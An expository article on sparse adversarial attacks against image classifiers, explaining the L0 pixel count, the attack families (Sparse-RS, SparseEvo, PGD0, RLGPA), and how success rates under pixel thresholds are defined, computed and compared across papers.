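# Attack success rate under sparsity thresholds: measuring and comparing sparse adversarial attacks

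## Sparse adversarial attacks and how they are run

A sparse adversarial attack changes only a few pixels of an image to make an image classifier err. Researchers use such attacks to measure how robust a classifier is. They often compare attacks by success rate, the share of test images on which an attack works while changing less than a small fraction of the pixels and staying within a set number of queries to the model.

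### Adversarial examples and the count of changed pixels

An image classifier takes an array of numbers (three colour values per pixel, each scaled between 0 and 1) and computes one score per class. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the predicted label becomes wrong. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering such examples experimentally in 2013.

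Most adversarial attacks limit how much the colour values may change, and they tend to alter every pixel by an amount too small to see. A sparse attack limits the number of pixels changed and usually lets each one take any colour the image format allows. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* that the altered pixels are then easy to spot, because their colour is often very different from that of their neighbours. They compare the threat to failed pixels or dirt on a windshield.

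The measure for sparse attacks is the L0 count. For an original image $x$ and an altered image $y$ with $d$ pixels and three colour channels, Croce and Hein define it as

$$\|y-x\|_0=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ \max_{j=1,2,3}\ \mathbf{1}[\,y_{ij}\neq x_{ij}\,].$$

The bracket equals 1 if channel $j$ of pixel $i$ differs and 0 if it does not, so a pixel counts once however many of its channels change. Papers call this count the "L0 norm", but it isn't a norm, because doubling a vector must double its norm and doubling a perturbation leaves the number of nonzero entries unchanged. It is still a proper distance between images, called the Hamming distance. The count jumps by one as soon as a pixel changes at all and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient for an optimiser to follow.

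Some papers measure sparsity by counting changed pixels, and others by counting changed colour values. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, count pixels, as Croce and Hein do. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, count single colour values. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, divide the number of changed colour values by the total number, and note that the result equals the fraction of changed pixels if all channels of a pixel change together. Otherwise, the two fractions differ. In a 32 by 32 image with 3,072 colour values, thirty changed values make up 0.98% of the total, but they may sit in ten pixels (0.98% of the pixels) or in thirty (2.9%). Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, treat limits on pixels and limits on colour values as two threat models that are "not directly comparable".

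The perturbed fraction is the number of changed pixels divided by the total number of pixels. Papers call it "sparsity" or "density", and somewhat confusingly, a lower sparsity means fewer changes. Most of the numbers come from CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and images that researchers usually resize to 224 by 224. The table gives the largest whole number of pixels that fits within each fraction.

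| Perturbed fraction | CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | ImageNet (50,176 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (0.001) | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5% (0.005) | 5 | 250 |
| 1% (0.01) | 10 | 501 |
| 5% (0.05) | 51 | 2,508 |

Fifty pixels are thus a tenth of a percent of an ImageNet image and almost 5% of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Targeted and untargeted goals

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any label other than the original one, which leaves nine possible labels on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. A targeted attack has to produce one wrong label chosen beforehand. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the smallest change to an image that works for an untargeted attack is never larger than the smallest that works for a targeted one.

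*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) shows a targeted attack on ImageNet in which changing 78 of the 50,176 pixels, about 0.16%, makes the model classify a traffic light as a street sign. Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, so experimenters tend to allow more effort for them. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, permit 500 queries per CIFAR-10 image for untargeted attacks and 2,000 for targeted ones.

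### What the attacker sees

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information they use. The existing categories were gradient-based attacks, score-based attacks and transfer attacks, which exploit the fact that an image that fools one model often fools another. To these they added decision-based attacks. For sparse attacks the levels that matter are these:

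- **White-box.** The attacker has the model itself, parameters included. One forward pass gives the scores, and one backward pass gives the gradient: for each colour value in the image, the rate at which the model's loss would change if that value moved a little. That is 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for an ImageNet image.
- **Score-based.** The attacker submits an image and gets back the class scores, ten numbers on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. (Some definitions also cover services that return only the top label and its score.)
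- **Decision-based.** The attacker submits an image and gets back the predicted label, with no score attached.

A decision-based attacker learns much less from a query than a score-based attacker does. Suppose changing one pixel lowers the score of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.60. A score-based attacker sees that the change helped and builds on it, while a decision-based attacker sees the same label as before and learns almost nothing. This is why Vo and colleagues describe the decision-based setting as the most restrictive. It may also be the most realistic, since Brendel and colleagues argue that deployed systems rarely expose their scores.

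More access doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, but a sparse attack may change a pixel from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound on the resulting error that grows with the curvature of the model's output around the image. It also measures how well the gradient ranks candidate pixels. On two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist sparse attacks, the pixels with the best predicted effect tended to be the worse choices.

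The definition of a "query" also differs slightly between levels of access. Zhou and colleagues count each image submitted for a label as one query, including the first check that the starting image fools the model. Cinà and colleagues, who work in the white-box setting, count the total number of forward and backward passes.

### Searching with a fixed number of pixels

Any pixel attack must choose which pixels to change and what colours to give them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats all such attacks as local searches over these two choices, where one rule proposes the next candidate and another determines whether the search moves to it. The main families differ in which quantity they hold fixed.

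A fixed-budget attack receives a pixel budget $k$ before it runs and looks for any misclassification that uses at most $k$ pixels. Sparse-RS, the score-based attack of Croce and colleagues, is the easiest to follow:

1. Pick $k$ pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour, with every channel at either 0 or 1.
2. Swap some of the chosen pixels for others, again with random extreme colours.
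3. Query the model. In the untargeted case, compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes.
4. Keep the swap if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.
5. Stop once the margin is negative, since the model then errs, or once the queries run out.

The number of pixels swapped in step 2 shrinks during the run, so the search makes large changes first and smaller ones later. Sparse-RS deliberately uses the whole budget of $k$ pixels, on the reasoning that larger changes should fool the model sooner. A success at $k=50$ therefore shows that 50 pixels are enough, but not whether 12 would also have been enough.

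White-box attacks can replace the random swaps with gradient steps. PGD0, from Croce and Hein, takes a step that may alter every pixel, then keeps roughly the $k$ pixels that have changed most from the original and restores the rest. Sparse-PGD, from Zhong and Liu, multiplies a mask that selects the pixels by a set of values that determines their colours. Because a mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel, updates the scores with gradient steps, and selects the $k$ highest-scoring pixels. Small updates often leave the top $k$ unchanged, so Sparse-PGD redraws the scores at random if the mask stays the same for three iterations while the attack is still failing.

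### Searching for the smallest change

A size-minimising attack searches for a misclassified image with as few changed pixels as possible, without a fixed pixel budget. There are two common ways to do this.

One approach starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and works back towards the original. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Pointwise attack, which adds salt-and-pepper noise until the model misclassifies the image. It then resets each altered pixel to its original value if the image stays misclassified, and stops when it can reset no more. Each test needs only the model's predicted label, so the attack suits decision-based access.

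SparseEvo, the attack of Vo and colleagues, takes replacement pixels from a second image. For a targeted attack, this is a picture of the target class, and for an untargeted attack, it is the original plus noise. Each candidate is a binary string with one digit per pixel, where 1 takes the pixel from the second image and 0 takes it from the original. The attack keeps a population of these strings, combines them, changes some ones to zeros, and gives an infinite penalty to any candidate that is no longer adversarial. It ranks the remaining candidates by Euclidean distance to the original, smallest first, although its aim is to change few pixels. Vo and colleagues report that this worked better than the sum of absolute changes, which an earlier white-box attack had used as a substitute for pixel count.

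RLGPA restores colour values in groups, using one label query per group, and undoes any restoration that makes the model classify the image correctly again. Large groups save queries early on, when many of the changes are redundant, but later they undo the misclassification too often. Zhou and colleagues therefore train a small reinforcement-learning agent to choose the size and order of the groups as the attack proceeds.

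All three attacks already have a misclassified image when they begin restoring pixels, so the query limit only determines how far they shrink the change. In a targeted attack, the starting image may be an entirely different photograph, with nearly every pixel changed. Each attack searches only among subsets of the changes in its starting image and adds no new colours, so another start might have allowed a smaller set. Needing a start that already works can be awkward outside classification. *SegPAR* (2026), which concerns models that label every pixel of a scene separately, had to redefine "attack success" before it could use Pointwise and SparseEvo.

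The other route needs gradients but no misclassified start. Sigma-zero, from Cinà and colleagues, replaces the L0 count of a perturbation $\delta$ with a smooth stand-in,

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta)=\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad \sigma=0.001,$$

where $i$ runs over colour values. A value that moves by 0.5 contributes 0.996, close to the full count of one. A value that moves by 0.01 contributes 0.09. The sum therefore approximates the count and, unlike the count, has a slope that gradient descent can use. Left alone, the descent tends to leave many values almost but not exactly at zero, and each of those would still count as a change. After every step sigma-zero therefore sets to zero all changes below a cutoff, and it raises the cutoff while the model errs and lowers it while the model is right.

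These are the attacks that recur in the comparisons:

| Attack | Year | Access | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 2018 | Decision-based | Size-minimising; resets noisy pixels one at a time |
| PGD0 | 2019 | White-box | Fixed budget; gradient steps cut back to $k$ pixels |
| Sparse-RS | 2022 | Score-based | Fixed budget; random swaps kept if they help |
| SparseEvo | 2022 | Decision-based | Size-minimising; evolves a pixel mask |
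| Sparse-PGD | 2024 | White-box | Fixed budget; gradient steps on mask and colours |
| Sigma-zero | 2025 | White-box | Size-minimising; descends a smooth stand-in for the count |
| RLGPA | 2026 | Decision-based | Size-minimising; a learned agent schedules group restorations |

### Why a reported count is an upper bound

None of these attacks is guaranteed to find the smallest possible number of pixels to change. There are about $3\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 pixels out of 1,024, not counting the choice of colours, but a large number of options doesn't by itself make a problem hard. In a perceptron, a model with a single layer, each input contributes separately to the output, so one can rank the inputs by how much changing them would help and start from the top. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that the problem is NP-complete for networks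 with several layers, where the effect of one change depends on the others. No known method is both exact and fast on every such network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result concerns the worst case, so particular images may still be easy.

Attack designers mostly acknowledge that their attacks may not find the smallest possible set of pixels to change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the pixel set that their L0 attack finds as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". Zhou and colleagues call RLGPA a heuristic, not a global optimiser.

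If an attack fools the model by changing 12 pixels, the true minimum for that image is at most 12 but could be lower. Only a count of one is certain to be the minimum, provided the model classified the original image correctly. Likewise, a fixed-budget attack that fails at $k$ pixels doesn't show that $k$ pixels are too few, because a better search might have succeeded. Schott and colleagues run many attacks on each image and keep the smallest change that any of them finds. This tightens the bound, but they note that they cannot rule out more effective attacks. Overestimating the minimum can also lower the measured success rate. For example, an image whose true minimum is 8 pixels counts as a failure at a threshold of 10 if the attack found only a 12-pixel change.

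## How success under a pixel threshold is defined and computed

Vo and colleagues count an attack on an image as successful if it produces an adversarial example whose fraction of changed pixels is below a given threshold. Their success rate is the number of successes divided by the size of the entire evaluation set. A misclassification that takes 30 changed pixels on a CIFAR-10 image (2.9% of the image) therefore counts as a success at a threshold of 5% but not at 1%.

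### The formula

Suppose an experimenter attacks $n$ images of $d$ pixels each and allows $Q$ queries per image. Let $m_i(Q)$ be the smallest number of changed pixels in any adversarial example that the attack has found for image $i$ within $Q$ queries. If it has found none, set $m_i(Q)=\infty$. The thresholded success rate at a threshold $\tau$ is then

$$S(\tau,Q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{m_i(Q)}{d}\le\tau\right],$$

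where the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. An image without an adversarial example adds nothing to the sum but still counts in $n$.

The attack success rate depends on both the pixel threshold and the query limit, so a plot usually fixes one and varies the other. Vo and colleagues fix the number of queries and plot the rate against the pixel threshold. Croce and colleagues fix the number of pixels, at 50 or 150 on ImageNet, and plot the rate against the number of queries.

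For a targeted attack, $i$ runs over pairs of an image and a target class. Vo and colleagues attack each of their 1,000 CIFAR-10 images towards all nine wrong classes (9,000 runs) and each of their 200 ImageNet images towards five random wrong classes (1,000 runs). An image successfully attacked for three of its nine targets adds three successes and six failures. Croce and colleagues draw one random target per image. Both report a "targeted success rate", but Vo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 rate weights all wrong classes equally for each image, whereas Croce and colleagues' rate depends on which targets were drawn.

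### The success curve is a cumulative distribution

A size-minimising attack runs without a threshold, so the smallest pixel count it finds for each image, $m_i(Q)$, is fixed once it has used its queries. The success rate at $\tau$ is the share of images with $m_i(Q) \le \tau d$, which is the empirical cumulative distribution function of these counts evaluated at $\tau d$.

The curve never falls as the threshold rises, because raising $\tau$ can change a bracket in the formula from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0. One run per image is enough to compute the rate at every threshold, without further queries. The curve is a staircase because the number of changed pixels is a whole number. On CIFAR-10, for example, every threshold from 10/1,024 up to just below 11/1,024 gives the same success rate.

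More queries can't lower the curve either, provided the attack keeps the sparsest adversarial example it has found. Pointwise and RLGPA only ever restore pixels or colour values, so their counts can't grow. SparseEvo is less obvious, since it ranks candidates by Euclidean distance and not by count. But it builds each new candidate from a subset of the pixels in its current best one, so its count can't grow either. (This applies to a single run. Sparse-RS stretches its schedule of large and small steps to fit the query limit, so stopping a 10,000-query run after 1,000 queries isn't the same as planning a run of 1,000.)

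Zhou and colleagues word the definition differently, as the percentage of images that "remain adversarial after reaching a given sparsity threshold". The two definitions are equivalent for an attack that only reduces the number of pixels it changes.

The median pixel count is where the curve crosses 50%, so readers can check a published median against published success rates. If the success rate at some threshold is above 50%, the median can't be larger than that threshold, and if the rate is below 50%, the median must be larger. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a white-box attack of the same name, reports a median of 4 pixels on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with its success rates of 29.06% at 2 pixels and 56.26% at 5.

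### Ten images, and what to do with a failure

In this example, a size-minimising attack is run on ten images of 1,024 pixels each. It finds adversarial examples for nine of them, with 5, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 20, 40 and 90 changed pixels, and none for the tenth. The table shows the success rate with the failed image included in the denominator, as the definition requires, and with it left out.

| Threshold | Most pixels allowed | Images within it | Rate, failure kept | Rate, failure dropped |
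|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 44% |
| 2% | 20 | 7 | 70% | 78% |
| 5% | 51 | 8 | 80% | 89% |
| 10% | 102 | 9 | 90% | 100% |

The median also depends on whether the failure is included. If it is counted as infinite, the fifth and sixth of the ten values are 12 and 15, so the median is 13.5 pixels (1.3% of the image). This median describes the whole set, since the attack succeeded on half of the images with 12 pixels or fewer and either needed at least 15 or failed on the other half. If the failure is left out, the median is 12 pixels (1.2%), which describes only the nine images on which the attack worked.

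The median over successes can make a worse attack look sparser. Suppose a second attack gets the same results on the first seven images but also fails on the two that took 40 and 90 pixels. Its median over successes is 10 instead of 12, although its success rate at the 10% threshold is 70% instead of 90%. The median with failures counted as infinite is 13.5 for both attacks, so it misses the extra failures but doesn't improve because of them. A median over successes is still reasonable to report alongside the share of failures. Dong and colleagues print the total fooling rate beside the mean and median, and the problem doesn't arise there because that rate is 100% for every attack with a mean and median.

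Croce and colleagues face the same difficulty with query counts. In their experiments on adversarial patches, they average the number of queries over all images, not only the successfully attacked ones, so that attacks with different success rates can be compared. A failure can be counted as the query limit. With pixel counts, it can be counted as the total number of pixels in the image, though the attack may never have tested a change of that size.

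The pixel threshold matters for attacks that must start from a misclassified image. In a targeted attack, Vo and colleagues start from a correctly classified image of the target class, so a valid start always exists and the attack can hardly end without an adversarial example. It can, however, end with almost every pixel still changed. In their targeted ImageNet test, Pointwise has a median perturbed fraction of 0.9997 after 10,000 queries and a success rate of 0%.

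In an untargeted attack on a robust model, the starting noise may not cause an error. SparseEvo's pseudocode draws candidates until it has a full population of adversarial ones (ten in the experiments), so it never stops on an image for which it finds none. RLGPA's pseudocode verifies the starting image but doesn't specify what to do if the check fails. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether to count such images as failures or drop them. Recording the share of pixels changed as infinite or as 100% gives the same success rate at any threshold under 100%, and the same median as long as fewer than half of the images fail. The mean density, however, is infinite in the first case and finite in the second. Dropping the images raises the success rate at every threshold where the attack had any success, and it excludes exactly those images on which the model was most robust.

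### A filter afterwards or a budget beforehand

Dong and colleagues distinguish static from dynamic evaluation. In static evaluation, the experimenter fixes the number of pixels before the attack runs and reports the share of images fooled. In dynamic evaluation, the attack uses as many pixels as it needs, and the experimenter reports the mean and median number of pixels used, along with the total fooling rate. They report both kinds for GreedyFool but only the static kind for PGD0, which does not determine a pixel count itself.

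The formula above suits the dynamic case, where the threshold is applied to the final pixel counts after the attack has run. Applying the same filter to a fixed-budget attack gives misleading results. Because Sparse-RS always uses its whole budget, a run with $k=50$ that fools the model on every image would score 0% at a threshold of 20 pixels, even if 20 would have been enough.

A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each point on the curve. Vo and colleagues do this for PGD0: they run it with several budgets and calculate the rate from the best results. In the notation above, if $K$ is the set of budgets tried,

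$$m_i=\min\{\,k\in K:\ \text{the attack fools the model on image } i \text{ with budget } k\,\}.$$

An image successfully attacked at 10 pixels also counts as a success at 20, even if the run at 20 failed. Without this rule, the success curve of a randomised attack could dip as the budget grows, although a larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does. The drawback is that each budget needs a separate run with its own queries. The tested budgets also limit the curve's resolution. If the experimenter tries 10, 20 and 50 pixels, an image that would have been successfully attacked at 12 is first counted at 20.

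Some attacks record a pixel count for each image but cap the search. CornerSearch, the score-based attack of Croce and Hein, tries changing one pixel, then two, then three, and stops at the first misclassification or at a maximum of $k_{\max}$ pixels. Its counts give the success rate at every threshold up to $k_{\max}$. Beyond that, the success curve is flat because the search has ended, so the flat part is not evidence that the remaining images are hard to fool.

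Even when an attack chooses how many pixels to change, capping that number during the run can give a different result from filtering by it afterward. GreedyFool adds pixels until the model misclassifies the image, then removes those the misclassification doesn't need. Suppose it adds 40 pixels and then removes 15. A 30-pixel filter counts this as a success because 25 remain, but a 30-pixel cap would have stopped the first stage before the model misclassified the image.

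### Which images are in the denominator

Vo and colleagues' "entire evaluation set" contains only images that the model classifies correctly, so every success is an error that the attack caused. Croce and colleagues use the same denominator when they compare query efficiency. They start with 500 ImageNet images and calculate the success rate over those the model initially classifies correctly.

When they turn to measuring how robust a model is, they switch to robust error, the share of all images that the model gets wrong under attack. It includes the images that the model got wrong before anyone attacked it. If $a$ is the model's accuracy on the unaltered images and $S$ is the success rate over the correct ones, the robust error is

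$$R=(1-a)+aS.$$

The difference is large for weak attacks. On the VGG network with 50 pixels, Croce and colleagues list a success rate of 8.3% and a robust error of 30.3% for the ADMM attack, with the same query limit. Solving the equation for $a$ gives an accuracy of about 76%, so roughly 24 of the 30 percentage points are mistakes the model makes without an attack. The two measures must be close for an attack that fools the model nearly every time, such as Sparse-RS (97.6% and 98.2%).

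The choice between the success rate $S$ and the robust error $R$ can change which of two models looks more robust, but not which of two attacks does better on the same model and images, because $R$ rises whenever $S$ does. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 95% and the attack succeeds on half of the images it classifies correctly, while model B has an accuracy of 76% and the attack succeeds on 40%. Model B has the lower success rate but the higher robust error, 54.4% against 52.5%. Robust error probably matters more to someone who relies on the model's labels, while the success rate is the better measure of how much the attack adds.

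Papers also differ in what they count as an error. Vo and colleagues compare the new label with the true one. Croce and Hein, and also Zhou and colleagues, count an untargeted attack as successful if it changes the label that the model gave the original image. The two rules agree on correctly classified images. But if the model calls a picture of a cat a dog, the attack has already succeeded under the first rule with zero changed pixels. Under the second, it still has to change the label from "dog", and changing it to "cat" would count as a success even though this corrects the model's mistake. Testing only on correctly classified images avoids the problem.

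### Ties, rounding and limits on colour

Vo and colleagues count successes "below the threshold", which is a strict inequality, while Croce and colleagues allow "up to" $k$ pixels and Dong and colleagues "at most" $m$, which both include the threshold itself. The difference rarely matters for thresholds stated as round percentages, because they seldom equal a whole number of pixels. For example, 1% of 1,024 pixels is 10.24, and 1% of 50,176 is 501.76. The difference can matter a good deal for thresholds stated in pixels. In the ten-image example, a limit of 10 pixels gives a success rate of 40% if ten is allowed and 30% if it isn't. Rounding can make the difference matter for percentages too. Ten pixels out of 1,024 is 0.00977, which passes a strict test against 0.01 but fails if someone first rounds it to two decimals.

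In the GreedyFool paper, "threshold" refers to $\epsilon$, the largest amount by which any colour value may change on the scale from 0 to 255, rather than to the number of changed pixels. This limit also affects the success rate at a given pixel count. With ten pixels on CIFAR-10, GreedyFool succeeds on 79.30% of images when colours can change freely ($\epsilon=255$) and on 67.13% when $\epsilon=100$. A pixel threshold therefore doesn't fully describe the test unless it's clear that each changed pixel may take any colour.

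### Pixels or colour values

The choice between counting pixels and counting colour values can change the results more than any of the conventions described so far. Sparse-RS handles a limit on colour values by treating the image as a grey one with three times as many "pixels". Croce and colleagues don't compare the two limits directly, and their results on CIFAR-10 with $k=24$ illustrate why. They tested two models that had been trained on attacked images (adversarial training), one using attacks with a limited Euclidean distance (L2) and the other using attacks with a limited sum of absolute changes (L1).

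| Robust error under Sparse-RS, $k=24$ | L2-trained model | L1-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 pixels | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| 24 colour values | 63.4% | 38.3% |

A limit of 24 pixels permits changes to as many as 72 colour values. Any change to 24 values touches at most 24 pixels, so the pixel limit permits everything the value limit does and much more. In the table, results under the two limits differ by 22 points on the first model and 43 on the second, so no fixed factor converts one into the other. The L1-trained model's lead in robustness also depends on the unit, at under 5 points for pixels and 25 for values. Croce and colleagues expected this, because changing only 24 values keeps the total change close to the size that the L1 training had prepared the model for.

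Dividing by the image size helps but doesn't remove the difference. If an attack changes $v$ colour values in $p$ pixels, then $p\le v\le 3p$, since each touched pixel has between one and three altered values. Dividing by the $3d$ values in the image gives

$$\frac{v}{3d}\ \le\ \frac{p}{d}\ \le\ 3\cdot\frac{v}{3d}.$$

The pixel fraction is thus at least as large as the value fraction and at most three times as large.

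RLGPA measures the perturbed fraction in colour values. Changing 24 of an image's 3,072 values therefore counts as 0.8%, but those values may be in 24 different pixels, which is 2.3% of the image's 1,024 pixels. RLGPA sorts and groups colour values individually, and nothing in its procedure keeps the three values of a pixel together. The fraction of pixels it changes is therefore probably higher than the fraction it reports, though how much higher isn't clear.

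The median check from earlier confirms that Zhou and colleagues count colour values, not pixels. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, they report a median count of 24.5 and a success rate of 59% at a threshold of 0.01. If 24.5 were a number of pixels, the median fraction would be 2.4%, and no more than half of the images could have met the 1% limit. As a number of colour values, it is 0.8%, which is consistent with the 59% success rate.

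Other papers mix pixels and colour values in a single line. *AdvMask* (2022) defines its L0 count as the number of nonzero elements, reports a value of 320.1 on CIFAR-10, and describes this as 10.42% of the pixels. *AutoAdversary* (2022) gives the same two numbers. But 10.42% is 320.1 divided by 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The share of pixels changed could be from 10.4% to 31.3%, depending on how many of each pixel's three colour values changed.

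Counting values instead of pixels can change the result of a comparison between RLGPA and SparseEvo, which takes whole pixels from its starting image. At a threshold of 1% on CIFAR-10, counted in values, each attack may change up to 30 values. Suppose SparseEvo finishes with 11 changed pixels (33 values) and RLGPA with 24 changed values, each in a different pixel. RLGPA then succeeds and SparseEvo fails if the threshold counts values, but both fail if it counts pixels, even though SparseEvo changes fewer than half as many pixels as RLGPA.

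Both counts are valid. If the attacker can alter single colour values, RLGPA's use of that freedom is legitimate, and SparseEvo is at a disadvantage because it searches in coarser steps. If the attacker's limit is on pixels, counting values makes RLGPA look better than it is. Anyone who claims that one attack is better than the other therefore has to specify the limit.

The published value curve does put bounds on the missing pixel curve. Write $S_{\text{val}}$ and $S_{\text{pix}}$ for the success rates in the two units. By the inequality above,

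$$S_{\text{val}}(\tau/3)\ \le\ S_{\text{pix}}(\tau)\ \le\ S_{\text{val}}(\tau).$$

Where the success rate rises steeply with the threshold, these bounds can be too far apart to rank two attacks. In the targeted test on an ImageNet ResNet50 with 20,000 queries, RLGPA's success rate is 3.5% at a 0.1% threshold and 75.5% at a 0.5% threshold, so its pixel-based rate at 0.5% could be anywhere between those two figures. SparseEvo's rate of 29.0% falls within that range.

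The choice of unit can also put an attack at a disadvantage. Vo and colleagues describe Pointwise as restoring one colour value per query, but they count pixels, and a pixel counts as changed until all three of its values are restored. Suppose Pointwise picks values at random on an ImageNet image, never repeats one, and every restoration preserves the misclassification. After 20,000 queries it has restored 13.3% of the 150,528 values. The chance that all three values of a given pixel are among them is about $0.133^3$, or 0.23%, so about 99.8% of the pixels still count as changed. Vo and colleagues report a median of 0.9975 at that point, which nearly matches this estimate. If they counted colour values instead, the changed fraction would be about 0.87.

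Zhou and colleagues report 0.66 for the same attack, dataset, goal and query limit. The unit explains only part of that difference. If the starting image differs from the original everywhere, 20,000 single restorations can't bring the fraction of changed values below 0.87, so the starting images or the implementation of Pointwise must also have differed.

Anyone who has saved the adversarial images can easily count both changed pixels and changed values without querying the model again. This would show whether a reported lead holds in the other unit. The comparison still wouldn't be entirely fair, since an attack that was trying to minimise values might have chosen differently if it had been minimising pixels.

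## The case for a fixed pixel budget on every image

A threat model describes what an attacker may do. With a pixel budget, the attacker may change up to $k$ pixels of an image to any colours. Anyone who accepts this threat model should give the attack $k$ before it runs and record only whether it succeeds. At $k=50$, a success with 12 pixels counts the same as a success with 50, because the attacker is allowed to do either. Each image also has its own budget, so the attacker can't use pixels left over from an easy image on a hard one.

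### What a fixed budget measures

For an image $x$, the allowed changes form the set

$$\Delta_k(x)=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_0\le k\ \text{ and every colour value of }x+\delta\text{ lies in }[0,1]\},$$

where $\|\delta\|_0$ counts pixels. The robust accuracy of a model $f$ at $k$ is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every allowed change:

$$A(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for all }\ \delta\in\Delta_k(x_i)\big].$$

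Nobody can test every change in this set, and an image that is still classified correctly after one attack might be misclassified after a better one. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on $A(k)$. Certified defences give lower bounds by proving that no allowed change can alter the label.

The best argument for a fixed budget is probably that it makes attacks easy to compare. If two attacks run on the same model and images with the same $k$, the one that leaves the lower robust accuracy is closer to the true value, however it works internally. A fixed budget also avoids having to decide what pixel count to give a failed attack, which a mean or median requires.

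A better attack can greatly lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. Schott and colleagues built two classifiers for handwritten digits, ABS and Binary ABS, and tested them on 100 images using their Pointwise attack with a budget of $k=12$ pixels. Robust accuracy was 69% for ABS and 77% for Binary ABS. Croce and colleagues later ran Sparse-RS on both models with the same budget and got 45% and 49%. On this small sample, the earlier figures had therefore overstated robustness by at least 24 points for ABS and 28 points for Binary ABS.

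A fixed budget also matches how people train models to resist sparse attacks. Zhong and Liu treat adversarial training as a two-level problem in which an attack looks for the allowed change that raises the model's loss most, and training adjusts the model to lower that loss. Testing at a fixed $k$ then measures roughly what the model was trained to do. The match isn't exact, because they deliberately train with a larger budget than they test with.

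### Why these attacks use the whole budget

An attacker who may change up to 50 pixels ($k=50$) can still make any change that affects only 12, so the highest loss an attacker can reach never falls as the budget grows. When attacks are scored by success rate at a fixed $k$, using fewer pixels brings no benefit and using more of the budget gives the search more ways to cause an error, so Sparse-RS always uses all $k$ pixels.

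The final pixel count of such an attack is therefore set in advance. At $k=50$, the average over a thousand images will be 50, or very slightly less if a random colour sometimes matches the original, even if changing a single pixel could have flipped the classification of many of those images.

Croce and Hein illustrate the trade-off with two attacks that also limit how visibly each pixel may change. σ-PGD always uses its full pixel budget, while σ-CornerSearch mostly changes only a few pixels. When each attack could change up to 100 pixels on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 27.6% under σ-PGD and 52.4% under σ-CornerSearch. σ-PGD therefore scores better at a fixed budget, although its changes are easier to spot.

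### How an attack that always succeeds can score badly

SparseFool is a white-box attack that tries to change few pixels but takes no pixel budget. Croce and Hein ran it on 89 correctly classified images from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with some of its classes merged into nine groups. It fooled the model on all 89, changing a median of 101 pixels. If only changes of at most 100 pixels count, it succeeded on 44 images, or 49.4%.

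CornerSearch failed on six of the 89 images even with up to 1,000 pixels, but it succeeded on 64.0% within 100. SparseFool's lead over CornerSearch therefore reverses under the 100-pixel limit. Giving an attack the budget in advance didn't guarantee a good result, since PGD0, the only one of the three that received $k=100$ as an input, succeeded on just 39.3%.

A size-minimising attack has two disadvantages under this scoring. It may reduce a change from 40 pixels to 30, which does not improve its success rate at $k=50$, yet still change 60 pixels on another image. It may also minimise something other than the pixel count. SparseFool, for example, minimises the sum of absolute colour changes because that is easier to optimise.

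Cutting the result down to $k$ pixels afterwards doesn't help much. Zhong and Liu report that the performance of SparseFool and GreedyFool drops drastically if one does this. That is what one would expect, since these attacks look for a change that is only just large enough, and removing part of it is likely to restore the correct label. In Zhong and Liu's CIFAR-10 test at $k=20$, SparseFool left 52.6% of the images unbroken on a robust model where Sparse-RS left 6.1%. ("Unbroken" means that the model still classifies the image correctly after the attack.)

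A supporter of fixed budgets would say that the low scores are correct, since an attacker limited to 100 pixels can't use a 101-pixel change. But a low score for one attack is weak evidence that the model is robust.

### Sparse-RS against the white-box attacks of its time

In their 2022 Sparse-RS paper, Croce and colleagues compared the method with white-box attacks on two normally trained ImageNet networks, a VGG and a ResNet. They used 500 images and $k=50$, and tested limits on pixels and on colour values separately. The table gives the robust error, so a higher value means a stronger attack. FMN and PDPGD are white-box attacks that minimise the number of changed colour values.

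| Limit | Attack | Access | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | Sparse-RS | Score-based | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| 50 pixels | PGD0 | White-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| 50 pixels | CornerSearch (100 images) | Score-based | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| 50 colour values | Sparse-RS | Score-based | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| 50 colour values | PDPGD | White-box | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| 50 colour values | FMN | White-box | 83.8% | 77.6% |
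| 50 colour values | SparseFool | White-box | 43.6% | 42.0% |

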